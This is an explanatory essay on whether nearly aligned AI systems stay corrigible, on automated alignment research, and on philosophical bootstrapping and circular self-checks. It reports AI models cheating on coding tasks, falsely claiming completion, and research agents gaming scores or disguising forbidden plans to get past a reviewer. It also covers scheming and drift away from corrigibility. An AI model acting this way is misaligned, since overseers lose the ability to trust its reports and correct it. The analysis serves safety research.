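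Christiano thinks corrigibility needs no special machinery in an "act-based" agent, which considers what its overseer would want it to do now and has no distant goal of its own. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer would prefer that. It doesn't need a detailed picture of human values to predict that people want the button to work and don't want an AI to lie to them. He also expects smarter systems to make such predictions more reliably.

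The basin matters for amplification because a team of aligned workers isn't necessarily aligned as a whole, and its aims may shift a little in every round. If the basin exists, the shifts only have to be small enough that the system stays corrigible and helps reverse them.

The argument that a nearly aligned system corrects its own flaws assumes that the system can detect its flaws, that it reports them for people to fix, and that the fixes work. If a system detects 80% of its flaws and reports 90% of those, and 90% of the fixes succeed, each round removes about 65% of the flaws. But a flaw that stops the system from detecting or reporting it can survive every round.

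Christiano acknowledged that his argument was informal and that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility. He also granted that a system that learns to be corrigible may stop being corrigible on unfamiliar inputs, just as anything else it learns may fail there. Because learned corrigibility can't protect against that kind of failure, he looked to adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and then train the system on them.

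Christiano also answered a warning, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is smart enough to reconsider the principle behind its behaviour. He replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it consults and might reinterpret.

### A ship tested on a lake

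Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that anyone will notice the most important flaws. He sees the basin as a description of ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it break, work out why and try again. This process works only while tests keep revealing faults.

Gillen's analogy is a new kind of cargo ship that its builder can test only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up immediately and are easy to fix. But the ship must survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and lake tests don't produce those stresses. The builder has to estimate what waves, salt and rust will do, then strengthen the parts to match. Fixing only the problems found on the lake will leave the ship too weak.

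For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen illustrates the hidden flaws with human psychology. People can have a desire that they never think about until it becomes achievable, and habits that pleased their parents and teachers may not survive close examination. Similarly, an AI might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, but only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As it learned more, it would stop caring about that approval.

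Repairs can remove nearly every flaw that the tests reveal and leave all the others. Steady progress on the tests could therefore mislead people, as could the wrong answers that Rajput and colleagues' verifiers accepted.

Gillen thinks a corrigible AI would help only a little, because it has no more experience of most of these future conditions than its developers have. He also doubts the fixes, because the easiest way to stop bad behaviour is to train the model on examples of it. Developers then can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test, and they no longer have the behaviour as evidence of a problem.

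One reply Gillen considers is that developers could let conditions change slowly and keep testing and retraining throughout. He answers that an AI capable of doing research would probably recognise the tests and could easily pass them. Another is that developers could read the model's written reasoning, but he expects many flaws not to appear there until the model meets a situation that triggers them. He accepts that every repair improves the odds, though he thinks the benefit runs out quickly.

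One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, where the AI encounters the new conditions, notices that something is off and warns people in time. Gillen agreed that this could happen when a change is gradual, such as when the AI slowly realises how little the overseer knows. But he expected many changes to be too fast, because people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often lose their religious faith in stages, as their suspicions grow, and Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy.

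Gillen and his critics have therefore not settled how much warning people would get. He still considers this way of building advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later, then judging roughly how likely each one was. He admits that this method could make his estimate too high or too low. The exercise gives good reason to think that passing the tests isn't enough, but his near-certainty comes from his own guesses about how future systems will work, which other people can't easily check.

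### Close in behaviour, far apart in design

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, relied on the basin in a proposal called Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST). The proposal would make corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal could give the AI a reason to resist correction. A year later Harms revised his view, partly because of conversations with Gillen.

Harms now thinks the basin picture combines two kinds of closeness. A system can be close to corrigible because it nearly always behaves as it should, or because a small change to its design would make it fully corrigible. If neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but can't reach it, going further would require an almost entirely new kind of mind, and a change that large could destroy the progress already made. Harms allows that a series of small adjustments might be enough, but he calls this a significant extra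 assumption.

He also found a serious mistake in his own definition of what a corrigible AI should maximise. In simplified form, the definition was the average of

*v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))*

Here *v* and *v′* are two randomly drawn sets of human values. *f*(*a*, *b*) is what the AI brings about when a person holds values *a* but acts like someone with values *b*. *v*(…) is how good the result is according to *v*. Harms meant the formula to reward an AI for letting people's actions determine what happens.

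Suppose people get 10 points when the AI does what they would want and 0 when it does what somebody else would want. An AI that always goes by people's actions then scores 10 − 0 = 10. A second AI goes by people's actions only when those actions don't match their real values, and otherwise causes a disaster worth −100 to everyone. The first term, where *v* and *v′* differ, is still 10. The second term, where actions and values match, is −100. The score is 10 − (−100) = 110, so the formula ranks the second AI higher. Real people mostly act on their own values, so they would get the disaster.

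According to Harms, no researcher who read his work seemed to notice the problem, although few people had checked the mathematics. Dropping the second term would remove this incentive but might encourage an AI to gather power while it waits for an ambiguous instruction to become clear. He now advises against using the formula at all. An AI that faithfully pursued the formula would have had no reason to report the mistake, because nothing was wrong by the AI's own standard.

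Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole, because people are more likely to recover from a near miss. However, according to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with him, essentially no empirical work has followed his proposal, and there have been no benchmarks or training runs. Nobody has tested whether this basin exists or measured how wide it is.

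### What keeps a changing system corrigible?

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked why a system that keeps learning should remain corrigible. A model that learns to predict text improves because every wrong prediction leads to a correction. Byrnes would accept the same argument for corrigibility if people could measure it perfectly and used that measurement in training. They can't, partly because corrigibility depends on the motive behind an action, which is hard to measure. The motive might drift while training improves what people can measure.

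Without an external measure of corrigibility, the system has to monitor itself. It must understand what corrigibility is, want to keep it, and know its own workings well enough to notice if it is losing it. But learning could change any of these, weakening the monitoring or the desire, or altering what the system takes "corrigible" to mean.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. It learns how deeply she cares about her best friend, and gradually starts to care about him too. It then considers what it would do if she ever tried to hurt him, and resolves to help her with everything except that. The exception seems harmless because the case will probably never arise, but it means the AI is no longer corrigible.

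Since a system can drift in many ways, Byrnes thought it unlikely that self-monitoring would catch them all. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that many separate claims can be true for one shared reason. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 requires that 1 + 1 isn't 3, isn't 4, and so on, but the number of these requirements is no reason to doubt it. Similarly, an intelligent system that wants to stay corrigible would avoid every change that it expects to make it less corrigible. Shah also pointed out that most of the glasses in his house are intact, even though most ways of handling a glass would break it.

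The disagreement is partly about whether the chances of missing each kind of drift are independent. Small chances add up quickly only if they largely are, as with the errors of separate workers. Another reply to Byrnes was that training probably changes a network in relatively few directions, so the kinds of drift that matter may be far fewer than the network's parameters.

Shah also pointed out that an AI whose only goal is to make money could drift away from that goal too, so the problem isn't specific to corrigibility. Byrnes agreed, but he had understood the basin as a proposed solution to this general problem, and he didn't think it worked. Shah's comparison with the glass also doesn't fit Byrnes's example, because the AI never chooses to care about the friend and, once it does care, doesn't want to change back.

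A third participant found it more plausible that a corrigible system will stay corrigible than that a partly corrigible one will become fully corrigible. He reasoned that a rough definition of "do what people want" might contain flaws that don't correct themselves, and Harms's formula turned out to contain one.

### The basin of good deference

Ryan Greenblatt asks for more than corrigibility in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling other serious risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks developers may have to defer in a hurry, which he considers hugely risky, and he would much prefer more time.

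Greenblatt defines AI systems as being in the Basin of Good Deference if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe on the way. A perfectly corrigible system could be outside the basin if, for example, it sincerely wanted people to stay in control but misjudged the danger and built more capable successors too quickly.

He admits he doesn't really know how good the first systems must be, but suggests that a reasonable target is to match the best human experts in safety research, judgement and clear thinking without quick feedback. His baseline for alignment is a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers. The systems must accept modification and shutdown through an official channel, and must still endorse their aims after long reflection.

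They also have to stay this way through a lot of work. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, which amounts to a decade or two of human work for each copy. Drift in their aims that is too slow to matter over a month of human work could matter a great deal over that span. But he thinks the first systems might only need to be reliable for a few years' worth of work, if they use that time to make themselves reliable for longer.

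Nearly aligned systems would mainly have to improve their own alignment, wisdom and judgement, and find better ways to test for these qualities in their successors. They would also have to protect people from outside dangers, such as other companies' AI systems, and gain time for safety work where they could. If safety work takes much more effort than making systems more capable, they may fall behind. People could make up for some of their weaknesses at first, for instance by keeping strategic decisions for themselves until later systems are good enough to make them.

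Greenblatt wants the first systems to be only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to supervise and less likely to scheme, which means covertly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he isn't sure how it works and worries that reaching it may be very hard. Given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks at over 90%.

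That estimate depends on the good start, and Greenblatt sets aside several of the hardest problems in achieving it. He mostly assumes that people have separately ruled out scheming, although he considers it a large part of the difficulty. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data or taken control of the systems with malicious inputs, and that the systems don't behave differently when they recognise a test.

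Greenblatt also assumes that, if none of the excluded problems is present, ordinary changes in conditions over time probably won't make good behavioural tests highly misleading. This conflicts directly with Gillen's argument. In the ship analogy, Greenblatt expects a careful builder to learn enough on the lake, while Gillen thinks the main danger is flaws that appear only at sea. Greenblatt doesn't claim that the tests would give strong assurance. He expects them to be difficult to build, and a mess if people have only a few months.

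### Research that people can check

Systems that work on their own alignment will do some research that people can check and some that they can't. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, people only need to see whether a score has improved. In normal science, they can run experiments, test predictions or check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

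Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, including experiments on how models behave after different kinds of training, and he is fairly optimistic about automating this work. AI systems could then run a huge number of experiments on the methods people would need to judge conceptual research, such as ways to detect scheming. They could also study how models' behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

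This applies bootstrapped oversight to research, and it gives the loop outside evidence as long as experiments can settle the questions. Carlsmith warns that scheming systems would undermine this approach, because they could sabotage their work or hold back good ideas. Even with honest systems, someone must decide whether an experimental result applies to a much more capable model, and no experiment on today's models can fully settle that.

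### Errors that reviewers don't see

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming, because alignment research includes many tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. People would then receive a convincing but wrong safety assessment, deploy a misaligned system and use it to assess its successor.

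Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why the errors of AI agents may be harder to find:

- **Training for approval:** Agents learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model that is taking it. Reviewers may not look for mistakes that a human researcher would hardly ever make.
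- **Arguments beyond human understanding:** A method for aligning very capable systems may rest on concepts that no person can follow.
- **Shared origins:** Agents with the same weights, data and training tend to make the same errors.

Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review. If agents start to design the measures of alignment too, a flaw in one will affect all later work that relies on it.

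Correlated errors can spoil an assessment even when every study in it is sound. Suppose the next model is thought equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten studies each report a result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how models work, and so count as only one piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance of scheming.

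In most fields, later research or practical failures eventually expose such mistakes. Here, an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions, as in iterated amplification, may make each one easier to judge. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing schemes have no good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

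The paper offers an argument and examples but doesn't measure how often errors escape review. Its examples of current misbehaviour are necessarily ones that people caught. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. To measure the undetected errors, it suggests giving agents research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the results to be in the agents' training data.

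### Ten flaws that people had already found

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on the part of alignment work that is easiest to check. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users' beliefs, invented facts and obedience to harmful requests. For each failure, the agents had to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks.

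The researchers ran five agents at a time, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it had closed between the model's old score and a perfect one.

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that improved two benchmarks by 40% but left a third unchanged therefore scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs.

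For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements were partial, and in two comparison runs on flattery, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others.

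Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison shows that repeated trial and error can work well when a program can score the results, but it gives little evidence that the agents have better research judgement.

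Another experiment came closer to a system aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the same kind of audit had guided the search, so the 65% probably somewhat overstates what Sonnet 5's data achieved.

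The study mainly tested one of Christiano's three premises, that fixes work. People had already noticed the flaws, defined them and built ways to measure them. The agents worked on the flaws because they were instructed to, so the results provide little evidence about whether a flawed system would want people to correct it. The process also wasn't a loop, since none of the newly trained models trained another. Chen and colleagues add that they didn't test whether the improvements would last through further extensive training on other tasks.

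The agents sometimes tried to get around the rules, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports as a success. But the reviewer that approved the agents' code and later confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed what the agents would miss. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

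For flaws that nobody has a test for yet, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation. The known failures of past generations would supply the right answers. The predictions would then be based partly on outside evidence, but the answers would omit any flaws that people never discovered in those earlier models.

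## Can a method vouch for its own reliability?

In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of agents running the same model. Philosophers have studied how much evidence such a check provides, though mostly for ordinary sources of belief such as eyesight and memory. They call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source's own reports as evidence that the source is reliable.

### The fuel gauge

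Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells the case, she looks at the gauge every day and reasons in three steps:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the tank.

After many days she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Most philosophers think she has not learned that it is.

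Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so her first two beliefs are justified each day, and the third follows from them. Generalising from many cases is usually reliable too. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though she never looked in the tank.

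The problem remains without the generalisation. In Titelbaum's variant, Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single look is enough for her to "prove" that it is always right.

Suppose Roxanne thinks her gauge is equally likely to be working or broken. Each observation should multiply the odds that it works by how much more likely that observation is with a working gauge than with a broken one. Her test always produces a match, whether or not the gauge works, because she takes the tank's contents from the reading. The factor is therefore 1, and the odds are still even after a thousand matches.

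Now suppose she checks the gauge, which has four levels, against a dipstick. A working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one that shows levels at random agrees 25% of the time. Each match multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 3.8, so five matches multiply them by almost 800 and make her 99.9% sure. The dipstick can be slightly inaccurate, but its reading has to come from the tank, not the gauge.

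Command R7B was in much the same position as Roxanne. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, it gave itself rising grades while its work got worse.

### Circular arguments and easy knowledge

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using a method to test its own reliability to asking a man whether he is honest. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gave the first detailed account of why such a test is circular.

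Suppose somebody checks a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% are true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. To check the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look, either at the bird or at a photograph of it. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. Alston calls it epistemically circular because anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the conclusion in practice.

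He calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. The senses, memory and reasoning are plausible examples. A fuel gauge is not basic, because we can check its readings with a dipstick.

Alston nevertheless thinks that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. If seeing a tree is enough to justify the belief that a tree is there, then beliefs like this one can support the conclusion that eyesight is reliable, even if no one has shown that beforehand. He rejects the stricter rule that people must first justify their trust in a source, because that justification would need its own justification, and so on without end.

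But a circular argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the source, since that person will doubt the premises too. It also doesn't separate good sources from bad ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston later admitted that if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its track record can show that too.

Stewart Cohen named the wider difficulty "easy knowledge" in 2002. It affects reliabilism and any other theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. In one of his cases, he and his son are looking at a table that appears red, and the son worries that it may be a white table under red lights. Cohen could reply that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. Each step seems acceptable, but the reply does nothing to settle the son's worry.

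The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, would leave them knowing nothing. They can usually find out whether a source is reliable only by checking some of its reports against a second source, which they would first have to know is reliable too. Nobody has an endless supply of sources, so the chain eventually returns to one already used. Ancient sceptics used this argument, known as the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve concluded in 2003 that knowledge must be either easy or impossible, and he accepted that it is easy.

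Others have looked for a third option. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, can say that people learn the facts and the reliability of their source at the same time. Van Cleve answered that the reasoning takes exactly the same steps as before, so the knowledge is just as easy to get. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to trust their most basic sources without evidence, because inquiry couldn't begin otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this shows only that such trust is sensible in practice, which a sceptic needn't deny, and finds no completely satisfactory solution.

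A language model isn't a basic source as long as somebody can check its answers in another way. But on a task beyond human scale, a bootstrapped loop could come close to being one. If only the loop's own models can evaluate a national economic plan, every check on their evaluations will rely on the same loop. A default entitlement to trust the loop would be much harder to defend than one to trust eyesight, since people can begin an inquiry without trusting the loop.

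### What was wrong with the test?

Vogel suggested banning the use of any rule of reasoning to establish that the same rule is reliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, tests this proposal on someone who checks his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he believes it is red and counts this as a success for his colour vision. After a run of successes, he concludes that his colour vision is reliable.

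Vogel wanted to block the last step, the inference from a perfect record to reliability. Cohen finds it odd to let a source establish its own perfect record but not its reliability, since nobody would attribute such a record to luck. He thinks the reasoning has already gone wrong once we count the first card as a success.

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a different rule, No Feedback. It applies when someone draws an intermediate conclusion from some evidence and uses it to reach a final conclusion. If the original evidence doesn't support the final conclusion by itself, the rule blocks the last step. A reading of "full" is no evidence that a gauge is accurate, so Roxanne can't use the reading to form a belief about the tank and then conclude from that belief that the gauge is accurate.

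Cohen objects that the rule would allow a person to believe that the card looks red and is red, but forbid him to conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one, which is the same thing in other words.

Weisberg also argued that bootstrapping remains a problem for people who already have good reason to trust a source. Somebody who knows that a newspaper is reliable could read it, believe every sentence, and conclude from its flawless record that it is even more reliable than she thought. Cohen replied that her earlier knowledge prevents this. If she knows that 90% of its statements are true, and errors are independent, the chance that ten statements in a row are all true is 35%. She isn't entitled to believe that the record is flawless, so she can't use it to raise her estimate.

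Titelbaum offers a more general diagnosis, which is that Roxanne's test couldn't have come out badly. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if three things hold at the start:

1. The person has no justification for the claim yet.
2. She knows that the investigation won't give her justification for denying it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

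His example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The jester obeys. Even if every story is true, it would be absurd for the king to count them as evidence, because he arranged to hear such stories either way.

A test can be genuine even when its outcome is guaranteed, as long as the person running it doesn't know the outcome in advance. Someone who drills directly above an oil field is bound to find oil, but the drilling is still a test because, as far as he knows, the hole might be dry.

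Titelbaum also proves that no-lose investigations are impossible if people can always tell when they lack justification. By the third condition, a lack of justification at the end of such an investigation would show that the claim was false. The second condition rules that out, so the person must end up with justification. She can work this out before she starts, in which case she already has the justification, and the first condition fails.

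Reliabilists can't use this escape, because on their view Roxanne's beliefs are justified if her gauge is accurate but not if it is broken, and the two cases look the same to her. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must either give up reliabilism and similar views or deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs.

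His diagnosis needs one qualification, because a source's own reports can sometimes be evidence against its reliability. Cohen notes that if the colours of objects had seemed to change from moment to moment, the person testing his vision would have had reason to distrust it. Alvin Goldman similarly noted that eyesight that failed at random would soon produce many contradictory beliefs. But if red things always looked green, the card test would turn up no inconsistency. In bootstrapped oversight, a self-check can likewise reveal random error but not systematic error.

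### How reliabilists reply

Van Cleve accepts in reply that circular reasoning sometimes works. Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, also defends the view that a belief can be justified even if the person isn't aware of what supports it. In earlier work he distinguished harmless from harmful circularity. The circle may be harmless unless the person already has reason to doubt the source. In that case she loses her justification for beliefs that come from it, so she can't use them to remove the doubt.

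Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge, so this doesn't explain what is wrong with her reasoning. But it applies to AI oversight, where known blind spots and correlated errors give people good reason for doubt. Even on this lenient view, a loop's favourable evaluations of itself couldn't reassure them.

Hilary Kornblith argued in 2009 that reliabilists needn't accept Roxanne's conclusion, because by their own standard bootstrapping is a bad way to form beliefs. It is unreliable, since it leads people to judge a source reliable whether or not it is.

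The procedure's reliability, though, depends on where people use it. If 95% of fuel gauges work, drivers who reason like Roxanne will be right about their gauges 95% of the time. But drivers who just assume that their gauge works will be right equally often, so the 95% reflects how many gauges work, and bootstrapping adds nothing to it.

### Testing one part of a theory with another

"Bootstrapping" has an older and more respectable meaning in the philosophy of science. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour observed that scientists often can't test a hypothesis without assuming other parts of the same theory. Newton, for example, assumed his laws of motion when he worked out the force on the planets from their orbits.

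Glymour argued that such tests can be perfectly good. Roughly, data support a hypothesis relative to a theory if scientists can use the theory to compute the quantities in the hypothesis from the data, and the values fit the hypothesis. There must also be other possible data that would have contradicted the hypothesis under the same computation.

Roxanne could run a test of this kind without a dipstick. Suppose her theory is that the gauge is accurate and that the car uses a fixed amount of fuel per kilometre. On Monday she drives 200 kilometres and the gauge falls from 40 litres to 24, so the car uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres. On Tuesday she plans to drive 150 kilometres, which should take 12 litres and leave the gauge at 12.

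She has used the gauge twice, first to work out the fuel consumption and then to test the prediction. But this time the test could have failed. If the gauge had stuck at 24 or dropped to 4, at least one part of her theory would have been wrong.

Heavy traffic could make the test fail even if the gauge is accurate, so she couldn't be sure that a bad result was due to the gauge. The test could also pass with a gauge that always shows twice the true amount, because she would overestimate her consumption by the same factor on both days. To catch that error, she could buy 10 litres at a petrol station and see whether the gauge rises by 10 or by 20.

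Glymour used the first weakness to explain why scientists value varied evidence. Two errors may cancel out in one test, but they are less likely to cancel out in another that combines the hypothesis with different assumptions. The kind of variety matters. A hundred more trips with the doubling gauge would all give consistent results, but one visit to the pump would expose the fault.

In 1983, David Christensen challenged Glymour's definition with artificial cases in which data met its conditions but seemed to have nothing to do with the hypothesis. A theory has endless logical consequences, and some of them can link almost any data to almost any claim. Glymour and others then added restrictions to exclude such cases. A separate objection is that support relative to a theory doesn't measure how strongly to believe the theory itself, since a wrong theory can also be consistent.

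This older debate bears on Roxanne's case. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue against Weisberg's blanket ban and hold that fairly modest restrictions are enough. Glymour's requirement that other data could have contradicted the hypothesis is a good candidate for such a restriction. It rules out Roxanne's original procedure, in which every reading counts as a success, and allows the test with the two trips.

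*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* makes a similar distinction about witnesses. It is dogmatic to trust a witness just because he says he is reliable. But if he has given a long and detailed account, people can examine it critically to judge how reliable he is, because its many parts could have conflicted with one another.

### Can agreement create credibility?

Several witnesses create even more chances for conflict. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered witnesses who are each rather unreliable but who independently tell the same detailed story. He thought their agreement could make the story very likely, and that memories support one another in the same way. But he held that each report must start with at least a little credibility of its own.

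In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour argued that Lewis's example shows the opposite, because if the witnesses are independent, their agreement can create credibility where there was none.

A small calculation tests both claims. Suppose two witnesses each choose one of ten equally likely answers, only one of which is right. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the other, and picks at random among the nine wrong answers otherwise. Both are right with probability *p*², and both pick the same wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*)²/9. If they agree, the probability that their shared answer is right is therefore

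*p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/9)*

| Each witness is right | They agree | Their shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% (chance) | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 11% | 36% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 38% | 95% |

Lewis was right that weak witnesses can support one another. Two witnesses who are each right only 40% of the time are right 80% of the time when they agree, mainly because two people who are wrong seldom pick the same wrong answer. But if the witnesses are guessing, an answer they agree on has the same 10% chance of being right as a single guess, however many of them agree. If they do worse than chance, agreement makes their answer even less likely to be right.

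Erik Olsson showed that, in general, if witnesses are independent in this sense and a single report doesn't change the probability of an answer, several matching reports don't either. Olsson also proved, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true, even when other things are equal.

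Bovens and Hartmann also studied witnesses whose reliability is unknown, which is closer to Roxanne's problem. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of being always right and a 50% chance of guessing at random among the ten answers. A single report doesn't change the probability that the witness is reliable. If two witnesses agree, the probability that the first is reliable rises to 85%. With only two possible answers it would rise to 60%, because guessers agree by chance more often when there are fewer answers. So agreement can be evidence of reliability as well as of truth, but only for someone who already gives the witnesses some chance of being reliable.

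BonJour's claim holds in some unusual cases. Michael Huemer pointed out in 2007 that Olsson's result depends on how independence is defined. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses know the answer and a 90% chance that both are misled, in which case each picks at random among the nine wrong answers. A single report is no more likely to be right than a random guess. Yet if the two agree, the probability that they are right rises from 10% to 50%, because witnesses who know the answer always agree and misled ones rarely do. People would still need a reason to think that the witnesses are related in this way.

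The more common kind of dependence makes agreement less reliable. If each witness is right 60% of the time, but the second copies the first in half of all cases, they are right 70% of the time when they agree, instead of the 95% they would reach if they were independent. If they never copy but always give the same wrong answer when both err, as the language models in Kim and colleagues' study often did, they are right only about 69% of the time when they agree.

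Dependence can also mislead people about how accurate the witnesses are. In the table, witnesses who do better than chance agree more often as their accuracy rises. If two independent and equally accurate witnesses agree on 38% of questions, people can therefore infer that each is right about 60% of the time, without knowing any of the right answers. But if two witnesses are guessing, and one copies the other on half the questions, they will agree on 55% of questions. Anyone who assumes they are independent will estimate their accuracy at 74%, when it is 10%.

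### What a supervision loop needs

These cases suggest three conditions: the test could turn out badly, the method has some initial credibility, and there is some independence. To meet the first, the people running a loop should be able to say before each round which result would count against the model being tested, and that model shouldn't be able to prevent the result by changing how it grades.

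Initial credibility requires evidence that the judges do better than chance on the kind of question at hand. A good average across all kinds isn't enough, because on some kinds, such as the one about river tunnels, agreement between the judges can still make a wrong answer look more certain.

To be independent, at least one check must get its information in a different way from the model or make different mistakes. It can be less accurate than the model. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with ten possible answers. If an independent judge who is right only 30% of the time agrees with the model's answer, that answer is 85% likely to be correct. A second model that is also right 60% of the time, but copies the first in half of all cases, is a weaker check than this judge.

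## How did science get reliable instruments from unreliable ones?

Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but the people who built the first thermometers had no such check for temperature. They could only compare one doubtful instrument with another, yet thermometers became very reliable. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang has traced how this happened, in a real example of a loop that started from a poor standard and improved it.

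### The problem of nomic measurement

A mercury thermometer shows how far mercury has expanded, and its scale converts the expansion into degrees. The conversion is right only if the thermometer's maker knows the law relating mercury's volume to temperature. To test that law, the maker would have to plot the volume against the true temperature, which only a trusted thermometer could supply. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws).

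The choice of liquid makes a real difference. Suppose makers mark each instrument 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between evenly. According to figures that Chang reports, the instruments agree at both ends and disagree in the middle:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

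At most one of these liquids can expand in proportion to temperature. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which by mixing hot and cold water and comparing thermometer readings with the mixture's calculated temperature. Equal amounts of water at 0° and 100°, for example, should give a mixture at 50°. When the calculated temperature was 40.0°, the mercury thermometer read 38.6°, the alcohol one 33.7° and the water one 19.2°, so he chose mercury.

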